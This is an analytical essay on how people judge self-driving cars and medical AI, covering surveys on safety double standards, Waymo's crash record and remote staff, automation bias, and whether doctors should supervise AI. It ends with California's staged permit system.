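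The participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did, and the median answer was 66%. Most drivers can be better than average if a few terrible ones cause most of the crashes, so in another survey, Shariff and colleagues asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, although only half of all drivers can be in the safer half.

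People who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car. That is logical, because someone who really had 66% fewer accidents than average would be worse off in a car that was only 50% safer, but these people overrated their driving.

In a final experiment, the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants put themselves at about the 61st percentile of drivers, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They also became less demanding of a human taxi driver but not noticeably less demanding of a self-driving car, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

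On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. This 11-point difference is the best measure of the double standard, because both groups used the same scale, and it is smaller than one might expect from the polls. People also want anyone else who drives them to be safer than most drivers, which accounts for much of the apparent special demand on machines.

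The answers were hypothetical. The researchers also ran the final experiment in May 2018, two months after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, so people may have been unusually wary of self-driving cars.

Shariff and colleagues also discuss "betrayal aversion", a particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect us. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People chose the first, even though it was less effective. A company that advertises its cars mainly as safer than human drivers may provoke the same reaction when one of its cars kills someone.

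### Who gets the blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) found that people do not always judge machines more harshly than they judge humans. The study described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other ready to step in. Participants rated how much each was to blame and how far each had caused the death.

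When a human and a machine shared the driving and only one made a mistake, such as swerving into a pedestrian after the other had steered correctly, people blamed the one who erred about equally whether it was the human or the machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, people blamed the machine less than the human.

The machine's average rating for the same mistake was 76 when it drove alone, 60 when a human was supposed to be watching, and 49 when the machine was the backup. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

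Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with makers of faulty driver assistance. The Florida crash verdict, in which the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla, is consistent with that concern. A company that removes the human driver loses this leniency. If the results carry over to medicine, the maker of autonomous clinical AI would probably be blamed more for a missed tumor than the maker of software that advises a radiologist.

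### Resistance to medical AI

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use health care from a computer than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the fear that software will overlook what is different about one's own case. In separate experiments, the resistance disappeared when participants read that the AI's care was personalized, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

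In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) concluded instead from the same data that people prefer an AI to a human provider when the AI is more accurate. In three of the experiments, participants rated their preference between a human provider and either an AI or a second human, and the researchers varied how well each performed. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the AI or second human. When the AI was more accurate, the average ratings were between 4.6 and 6.0. Participants preferred a more accurate second human even more strongly, which is the difference Longoni and colleagues had emphasized.

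In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues replied that people weigh their resistance to medical AI against other considerations. On this view, being provided by a machine counts against a medical service roughly as a higher price would, and enough extra accuracy makes up for it.

In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024) asked 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine visiting a health center. Each read 12 descriptions, in which a doctor alone, a doctor with an AI system or a chatbot alone gave a diagnosis in one of four fields of medicine. People trusted the doctor alone most and the chatbot alone least. The ranking was the same for how satisfied they would be, how much they would reveal about their health and how closely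 they would follow the advice.

Riedl and colleagues didn't vary accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much more accurate a chatbot would have to be to overtake a doctor. They also collected the answers in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that November.

The preference for a doctor without AI may not hold in general. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review of research, found that most cancer patients wanted a doctor who used AI. In one study it covers, 83% of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a doctor alone or AI alone. Patients may like software that helps read a scan but dislike a doctor consulting a chatbot while talking with them.

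People don't always prefer the more accurate source, either. Patients in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* preferred to hear about their surgery from a human doctor, even if an AI could give them much better information. They may have wanted reassurance or a chance to judge the doctor, which better information wouldn't provide.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and sometimes to ask remote staff for confirmation. The requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, sometimes several at the same intersection, while human drivers honked and went around them. Videos spread online,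 and a city supervisor called for a hearing.

Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections during the outage. None of them crashed, and nobody was hurt. Slotkin uses the episode to argue that being safe and feeling safe are different. Stopping when the right move is unclear may be the safest thing a car can do, but it looks like a breakdown to everyone nearby. A month later, his own Waymo sat behind a dumpster at a green light. Although he had just argued in the New York Times that the cars save lives, he couldn't stop feeling that this one was broken.

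The protest was about more than appearances, though. Stalled cars can hold up an ambulance. Waymo's remote staff couldn't cope when many cars needed help at once, and an earthquake could cause the same problem on a larger scale. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars avoid collisions at dark intersections, but the people stuck behind them were complaining about blocked roads.

### Should car companies measure how safe people feel?

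Slotkin thinks medicine has already worked on this problem. Hospitals used to assume that patients would trust them if the treatment went well. Thomas Lee, a doctor who spent years at Press Ganey, which surveys patients for hospitals, told Slotkin that when patients lost trust, the cause was rarely a clinical error. One patient, for example, had noticed a used bandage on the floor. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, so they judge what they can see. Slotkin compares the stalled Waymos to the bandage.

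In 2008 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, began publishing how patients at nearly every hospital rated their experience. By 2012 it had tied hospitals' payments to the results. Lee thinks car companies should likewise measure how safe people feel, as carefully as they measure crashes, and publish what they find.

The car industry has suffered before from ignoring how a safety device feels to drivers. In 1974, regulators required that new cars not start until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. The device worked, but a heavy bag of groceries on the front seat could also keep the car from starting, and drivers hated the device so much that Congress outlawed it within a year.

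Some engineers want to treat distress as a hazard in its own right. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues for assessing the risk of psychological discomfort, and *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a way to build this assessment into existing safety engineering.

Publishing such measurements is a good idea, but copying the hospital surveys would leave out many of the people affected. Hospitals survey their patients, so a robotaxi company that copied them would survey its riders, who have already chosen the car. That survey would miss most of the fear among pedestrians. In YouGov's poll, 62% of Americans said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them.

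A company could raise its trust scores without making its cars any safer, for example by hiding from passengers when the car is unsure what to do. The aim should be for people to trust a car about as much as its safety record deserves. A driver who dozes off with Tesla's Autopilot running overestimates how safe he is.

### Is the stricter demand a mistake?

Slotkin argues that holding self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers leads to more deaths because it slows the spread of safer cars. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers.

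Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, waiting for safer cars can lead to more injuries. If a city banned Waymo's cars until they had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, every million miles that people drove in the meantime would bring about 3.1 extra injury crashes. Once the safer cars arrived, they would avoid only about 0.3 more per million miles than the cars the city had banned. The ban would prevent injuries overall only if each year of it made the safer cars arrive more than ten years sooner.

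This is a strong argument against demanding near perfection from a car with Waymo's record, but a weaker one against asking self-driving cars to be somewhat safer than human drivers. People have reasonable grounds for asking for that extra safety.

Self-driving cars impose a risk on people around them who never agreed to it. That supports requiring the cars to be at least as safe as human drivers, but it doesn't explain why they should be ten times safer. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favorably than drivers did.

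Someone who distrusts a company's figures can sensibly ask for a larger safety advantage over human drivers. If the company might be missing half of its cars' crashes, it would have to report at least 50% fewer crashes than human drivers have before anyone could be sure its cars were even as safe. Waymo's margin is much larger, since its true injury rate would have to be more than five times the published one to reach the human rate.

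**Nobody to answer for errors.** Slotkin suggests that people forgive a human driver more easily because there is someone who could have acted differently. After a machine's mistake, they may have only a faceless company to deal with. A victim who can't get compensation or an explanation suffers more from the same injury, so it makes sense to want fewer such injuries. But people who still get hurt need clear liability and honesty, which a lower crash rate doesn't provide. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault, and a 2010 study found that claims and lawsuits had fallen.

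The best of the four reasons for asking more of machines is that their faults are repeated across a fleet. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars must become "magnitudes safer" than people for companies to expand.

In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 100 people a year. Driverless cars replace them and injure 20 in a normal year, but each year there is a 10% chance that a faulty update injures another 1,000 people before the company fixes it. The cars would injure an average of 120 people a year, more than the human drivers did. Yet there is a 59% chance that the first five years would pass without a faulty update, and during those years the cars would appear 80% safer.

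These numbers are deliberately extreme, since a company would probably notice such a fault and stop its cars within days. If the chance were 1% a year, the average would be only 30 injuries. But the city can't tell from the crash record alone which situation it is in. Trying each update on a few cars first addresses this concern better than lowering a company's average crash rate a little further.

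These are good reasons to require outside checks and a clear safety margin over people, but not perfection. On city streets, Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes is large enough to meet the requirement for a clear margin.

People also need better reasons to ban driverless cars than to avoid them. Anyone can refuse a ride out of dislike, but a ban would send neighbors who wanted the safer car back to human drivers. In YouGov's poll, 51% of Americans opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town.

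### The patient who chooses an AI service

A patient who chooses an AI service accepts the risk herself, so the complaint about imposed risk mostly doesn't apply unless she has no real choice, for instance because her insurance won't pay for a doctor. People with little money are the most likely to lack that choice, and they are also the most reluctant to use AI. Yam and colleagues found that 59% of lower-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills, with or without human review, compared with 86% of upper-income adults.

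Doubts about company data are more serious for a patient than for a passenger, because a patient may never learn that her diagnosis was wrong. Whether anyone will take responsibility for an error depends on the service, but she can look for a maker that accepts liability, as the company behind IDx-DR does.

Repeated faults matter less to one patient than to a health system, because her own risk is the same whether or not the software makes the same mistake with others. But they make a second opinion from the same software less useful. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 10% of patients. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 1%. Software that also misses 10% would probably still miss close to 10% if asked twice. Doctors tend to struggle with the same hard cases, so the real benefit of a second doctor is smaller, but the patient should still get her second opinion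 from a person or from unrelated software.

Patients also have a reason for caution that passengers don't. The people in Longoni's experiments feared that software would overlook what was unusual about them, and sometimes it does. A program can be accurate on average and still be unreliable for patients on dialysis, so someone with a rare condition is right to ask how it performs on people like her.

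Distrust can also make a medical service less effective. A nervous passenger in a self-driving car arrives as safely as a relaxed one, but Riedl's participants expected to tell a chatbot less about their health and to follow its advice less closely. Suppose an AI recommends the right treatment to 90% of patients and 60% of them follow its advice, while a doctor is right for 80% and 80% of them comply. The AI would get the right treatment to 54% of patients and the doctor to 64%, but a trial that counted only correct recommendations would rank the AI higher.

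## Whether a human supervisor makes automation safer

A human supervisor makes a machine safer only by noticing its mistakes in time and correcting them without adding as many new ones. Both tasks get harder as the machine improves. Even so, most Americans want to be able to take over from a driverless car, and the American Medical Association (AMA) wants doctors to stay in charge when AI helps treat patients.

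### Why people struggle to watch reliable machines

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals from submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

People also tend to miss things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A doctor checking software that is wrong once in a hundred cases has a similar task.

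Even an attentive supervisor may accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The law professor Nicholson Price said in an interview with Michigan Law that clinicians often have no time to double-check software and tend to defer to a machine that has done a good job for a while.

Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, that tested how errors in AI suggestions affect physicians' diagnoses. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and access to AI suggestions. Physicians whose suggestions were all accurate averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score. The others averaged 73.3% when the researchers planted errors in three of the suggestions, even though all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered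 how to evaluate AI's answers. In an American study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a biased model than when they had no help.

In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter describes a doctor who has learned to trust software because it was right the last 20 times. That is weak evidence, because 20 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 14%, according to the formula RAND used for fatal crashes.

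Supervisors also get out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers automate the routine work and leave operators to handle the emergencies, which require the most skill.

Drivers also need time to take over. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control after a request from the car. Those who had been reading typically took about six seconds, and a car going 65 miles per hour travels about 570 feet in that time. The drivers faced no emergency, and people react faster when they see one, but a driver who takes the wheel quickly may still not know what is in the next lane.

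### What happened with driver assistance

Federal investigators found the same problems in Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation that ended in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In 59 crashes, the driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, for at least ten.

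NHTSA concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road, given how much of the driving Autopilot did. Tesla had recalled about two million cars the previous December to add stronger warnings. NHTSA then began investigating whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

These figures don't show that a driver with Autopilot is more dangerous than a driver without it, because a crash database includes the times supervision failed but omits the times a driver braked soon enough to prevent a crash. In 2024, IIHS researchers reported that they had found little evidence in insurance and crash data that this kind of partial automation prevents crashes.

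Automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end collisions by about half. The human drives, and the software intervenes only when a crash is close. The software can watch the road for hours without getting bored, so it is better suited than a person to waiting for a rare event.

### Why Waymo removed the driver

In about 2013, Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways, as part of the project that became Waymo. The employees had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were recording them. One of them, in a car going 65 miles per hour, turned around to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had also filmed people napping and putting on makeup. He said they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google stopped developing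 a product that relied on the customer to take over.

Waymo kept using trained test drivers, though, and its figures suggest they were useful. In 2020 it published a record of 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all with a test driver at the wheel. Its cars had been in 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo then simulated what would have happened if the test drivers hadn't taken over, and found 29 more. If the simulations were right, the drivers prevented more than half of the contacts that would otherwise have happened.

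Test drivers probably did better than commuters because they were trained and had fewer distractions. But Uber's test driver in Tempe was also a professional, and she wasn't watching the road. Companies need to check that professional supervisors are paying attention, and Uber rarely did.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo's cars still get help from remote workers. In an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane, the software can send a worker a question and camera images. Waymo says that the worker can answer or suggest a path but can't steer the car, and that the software can reject the suggestion. In February 2026 the company told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

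That is one person for every 43 cars, so the workers can't watch each car drive. They don't suffer from the boredom that affected Google's commuters, because they see only situations that need an answer. But they can still be wrong. In January 2026, according to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo in Austin prompted a remote worker to say whether a stopped school bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

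The arrangement also depends on the software detecting when it needs help. A car that fails to recognize a work zone, as some Waymos did in May, won't request help with it. If too many cars request help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut, they wait in the road for a response.

### The argument that doctors make AI worse

Most of the medical software discussed today relies on a doctor to supervise it, as a Tesla relies on its driver. The August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that this supervision will soon harm patients. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. The claim covers only five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, choosing treatments and managing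 chronic disease.

The essay's main evidence about supervision is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing the two improved the results when people were better than the AI at a task, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse. Medical Economics reports that the essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

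The essay offers two explanations. Doctors may reject good advice because they distrust algorithms, a reaction that appears in about three-quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. They may also lose their skills as they come to rely on AI.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that, in one example, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for physicians who worked without it. In the analysis of 106 experiments, people working with AI also did better on average than people alone. A hospital that now relies on doctors could therefore gain from giving them AI, even if AI alone would be better still.

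Emanuel explained the problem with supervision to Southwick by imagining AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who corrects such a system is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Suppose that:

- e is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong
- d is the share of those wrong decisions that the doctor corrects
- f is the share of correct decisions that the doctor replaces with wrong ones

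Let e be the software's error rate, d the chance that the doctor corrects a wrong decision, and f the chance that the doctor spoils a correct one. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, or equivalently, if d ÷ f is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the doctor must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a correct one. At an error rate of 1%, the doctor must be more than 99 times as likely, and at Emanuel's 0.1%, more than 999 times.

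This is a good argument against having doctors second-guess very accurate software on close calls. It is a weaker argument against having someone check for dangerous mistakes, because the formula counts every error equally. Replacing one suitable antibiotic with a slightly worse one usually does little harm, while stopping a tenfold overdose may save a life. A pharmacist who intervenes only when a dose looks dangerous will rarely overrule a correct decision, and can do some good even if the software is almost always right.

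Eric Topol said the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven", because most of the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulations. An exception is a 2023 randomized trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of voice software. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients under ordinary care. The trial had only 32 patients, but it is evidence that a doctor need not approve every dose when the software follows dosing rules that clinicians have chosen.

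The essay also treats older evidence unevenly. An analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. As epocrates points out, the essay dismisses this analysis because 80 of the studies tested old versions of ChatGPT, but it relies on evidence from GPT-4 and other models that newer ones have since replaced. Newer models would probably strengthen the case that AI beats doctors at written diagnosis, but researchers would have to run separate new tests of how well doctors supervise them.

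Two of the four authors would profit if health systems accepted the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides virtual primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Neal Khosla has said he founded Curai to prove that AI could outperform people at medicine's core cognitive work. These interests are a reason to look closely at which studies the essay leaves out, though they don't make the 106 experiments wrong.

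### Whether doctors read the AI's advice

Emanuel and Baker-Butler think the best real-world evidence for their view is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital system in California. Before each visit, software from K Health asked the patient roughly 25 questions, checked the medical record and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and could read the suggestions.

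Other physicians later rated both sets of recommendations:

| Rating | AI's recommendations | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's advantage came largely from urinary complaints, where physicians often skipped tests that guidelines recommend. The physicians did better when a patient's story changed during the call, or when they saw something on video that the patient hadn't described. They also sent fewer people to the emergency room unnecessarily.

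Emanuel and Baker-Butler say the physicians did worse than the AI even though they had access to its advice. But the physicians had to scroll down to see that advice, and nobody recorded whether they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this "the major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*. If most of the physicians never scrolled down, the study compares AI with doctors working alone and provides no evidence about supervision. If they read good advice and rejected it, Emanuel and Baker-Butler are right. Researchers could find out by having a later version of the software log when a doctor opens the recommendations.

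Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, raises other problems with the study. The software gave no advice in 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, because its confidence about whether the patient needed emergency care was too low. The researchers left these visits out, although a doctor has to deal with the hard cases too. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. When the AI and the physician differed, the raters disagreed so widely that more than half of the cases went to a third rater.

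The ratings also allow an estimate of what good supervision might achieve. In 58.3% of visits, the AI's and the physician's recommendations were both rated optimal. At least one was optimal in about 86%, so a doctor who always picked the better recommendation would have beaten the AI by nine percentage points. No real doctor could do this every time, but the AI and the physicians often made different mistakes, so a team could do better than either alone.

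### When software checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs the clinics in the Kenyan trial, reverses the usual roles. Its clinical officers make the decisions and a language model called AI Consult checks their notes in the background, which is more like automatic emergency braking than Autopilot. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* describes how AI Consult shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects.

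In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri says a child "would have just gone home" if the tool hadn't caught his illness. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

The first study of the tool found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, but OpenAI and Penda Health published it themselves, as Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* notes. The Gates Foundation funded the later randomized trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In that trial, the tool improved clinicians' records but did not clearly improve their patients' health. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool.

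The trial also provides some of the best evidence for Emanuel's complaint about doctors who overrule AI. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. But the clinicians followed the advice fully in just 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28%.

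Some of those responses may have been better than they looked, because the experts had only the written record, while the clinicians had met the patients. Even so, the clinicians probably ignored a good deal of sound advice. The tool might have helped patients more if the clinicians had followed that advice.

People and software also did well together in the Swedish mammography trial, and the JAMA essay makes an exception for radiology because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists. The Swedish and Kenyan trials show that adding AI to clinicians can improve care or save work. But neither had an AI-only group, so they can't test the JAMA essay's prediction that removing the clinician would improve care further.

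### Do doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the system was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

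A drop of six percentage points is large and fits Bainbridge's warning. If the drop reflects lost skill, a hospital can't count on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes or to manage when the computers are down.

But the researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the three months before doctors began using AI and 1,382 in the three months after (648 without AI and 734 with it), an increase of about 74%. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the old rate. Deskilling can't easily explain why doctors did worse with AI than they used to do without it, unless they had become less attentive and the AI didn't make up for it. A change in workload or in the patients could explain both declines.

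The Kenyan experience suggests that the design of the software matters. Clinicians in the first Penda study triggered fewer red alerts as the months passed, as one would expect if they were learning from the alerts. They had to commit to a decision before they saw the software's feedback. An endoscopist using AI, by contrast, sees its marks while still searching and may learn to wait for them.

### Are doctors like drivers with safety features?

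In their September 2026 reply in Wachter's newsletter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping a physician in the loop to keeping people at the wheel of cars with automatic safety features. They write that these cars "still kill 70% more people" than Waymo would.

They link the figure to a research article, but Waymo's driving record can't establish any such figure for deaths. The 2025 paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* was, by its own account, the first such study to reach statistical conclusions about more serious crashes. Its most severe category combined deaths with serious injuries.

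The count of fatal crashes does happen to give 70%. Waymo's cars were in two, and human drivers would have been in about 3.4 over the same distance, which is 70% more. But two crashes are too few to show that Waymo is safer, and the 3.4 comes from all drivers, including people in old cars with no safety features.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler would have had a much stronger case if they had written about injuries, because Waymo's cars lead to far fewer injury claims than even recent models driven by people.

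The comparison also reverses the roles of human and software, which better numbers wouldn't fix. Automatic braking backs up a human driver, while a doctor who approves an AI's decisions is backing up the software. Driving with Autopilot is the closer parallel, and the NHTSA investigation and Google's videos of its employees support Emanuel and Baker-Butler's argument better than the statistic they chose.

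Wachter gave Emanuel and Baker-Butler the last word and didn't discuss the figure. He agrees with them that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions once someone has assembled the facts, and he expects it to learn to assemble them too. But he finds their argument "too techno-optimistic". His original essay had compared doctors to hotel doormen, who do many useful things besides opening the door, so a hotel that replaces them with an automatic door loses more than it expected. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered that doormen, unlike doctors, don't make deadly mistakes.

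The AMA makes a case similar to Wachter's. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in an interview with Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want to go to the emergency room and "be treated by an LLM". He doesn't think performing a diagnostic test amounts to practicing medicine. The AMA's framework gives physicians the job of weighing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals.

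These are good reasons for patients to have a doctor, but they don't show that the doctor should approve everything the software does. Software could read a patient's scan without the doctor's review, while the doctor explains the diagnosis, helps her choose between surgery and waiting, and notices that she can't afford a drug. The AMA also represents doctors, whose work is at stake, so its position deserves the same scrutiny as the Khoslas'.

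### Approving, referring and auditing

A doctor can supervise software by approving each case before anything happens, handling only the cases the software refers, or checking a sample of decisions afterward. Much of the dispute treats these as a single arrangement called "human in the loop."

Having a person approve each case is the only one of these methods that can stop an unexpected mistake before it reaches the patient. It works best when the mistake is easy to see and the reviewer has time to look. It also exposes the reviewer to automation bias and to pressure to agree. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a hypothetical endocrinologist who judges a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while AI flags it as probable cancer. Agreeing with the AI could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means extra paperwork, and blame if the AI turns out to be right.

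Referring only some cases to doctors saves their attention for the ones most likely to need it. K Health's software did this when it withheld its advice, and Waymo's cars do something similar when they contact remote staff. Referral can catch blurred images, unusual patients and close calls if the software detects them, but it misses errors the software makes with high confidence.

An audit comes too late for most of the patients in the sample, but it can reveal a mistake that the software keeps making with high confidence. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. A hospital would need to check far more cases, about 2,300 from before an update and as many from after it, to detect reliably that the update had raised the error rate from 1% to 2%.

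The methods might compare as follows for a hypothetical program that handles 100,000 cases a year and gets 1,000 wrong. If doctors must approve every decision, they correct 30% of the errors but make 0.5% of the correct decisions wrong. If the program instead refers to doctors the 10,000 cases where its confidence is lowest, which include 600 of its errors, they have more time for each case and get 300 of the 10,000 wrong. An audit then checks 2,000 of the remaining cases each year.

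| Arrangement | Cases doctors handle | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0 | 1,000 |
| Doctors approve every case | 100,000 | 1,195 |
| Doctors handle referred cases | 10,000 | 700 |
| Referral and an audit, after one repair | 12,000 | 500 |

The last row covers the case where half of the 400 errors left after referral come from one fault. The audit would find about nine errors, four or five of them alike, which might be enough for someone to look for a common cause and have the maker fix it.

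The ranking could easily change. If doctors who had to approve every case changed only 0.2% of the correct decisions to wrong ones, about 900 errors would reach patients, and approval would be better than no supervision. If the program's uncertainty estimates were poor, referral would lose much of its advantage. A hospital can measure both in a trial before deciding how to use its doctors.

The severity of the errors also matters. An audit is a reasonable safeguard for eye screening, since a patient whose disease the software missed can often come back for treatment, but a poor one for insulin, where a single overdose can kill. For insulin, the hospital could require a doctor's approval for any dose above a set limit, so that the doctor reviews a few high doses instead of hundreds of ordinary ones.

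## How permission is granted in stages

A regulator can permit a small, closely supervised trial of a machine, then reduce the supervision or widen the operating limits as the evidence improves. California has handled self-driving cars this way for more than a decade, and in 2026 Utah began doing the same with software that renews prescriptions.

### California's permits

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

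| Permission | Who is in the car | What the company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit to test with a driver | A trained test driver | Test the car under controlled conditions and show that it can pay $5 million in damages |
| DMV permit to test without a driver | Possibly nobody | Set up a communication link with the car, tell police and fire crews how to deal with it, and tell local officials where it will drive |
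| DMV permit for public use | Members of the public, or nobody | State the car's operating limits and certify that it is safe and obeys traffic law within them |
| Commission permit for paid driverless rides | Paying passengers | Hold the matching DMV permit and file a passenger safety plan |

Waymo took almost five years to complete the later stages. In October 2018 it became the first company allowed to test cars without a driver in California, and in August 2023 the commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

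Testing with a driver provides evidence about the software, but not about how quickly remote staff will respond or whether firefighters can move an empty car. A company therefore also needs a period of driverless testing before it takes passengers.

Driving a set number of miles is weak evidence of safety. A 2025 draft of the DMV's new rules required at least 50,000 test miles at each stage before a company could apply for the next. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, an ordinary driver would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes over that distance. That many test miles could expose a very bad system but would be too few to distinguish a good one from an average driver.

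Completing the stages doesn't guarantee that a company will stay safe or honest. Cruise received permission for paid driverless service on the same day as Waymo and lost its DMV permits less than three months later.

Waymo also expanded in stages. It began with volunteer passengers in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. It opened them in San Francisco, which has hills, fog and crowded streets, in June 2024, and in Los Angeles that November. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate was only slightly higher in those two cities than in Phoenix, which suggests that the software adapted well to new city streets. It adapted less well to freeways, where California restricted Waymo because of construction zones about a year after public rides began.

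### Arizona's looser approach

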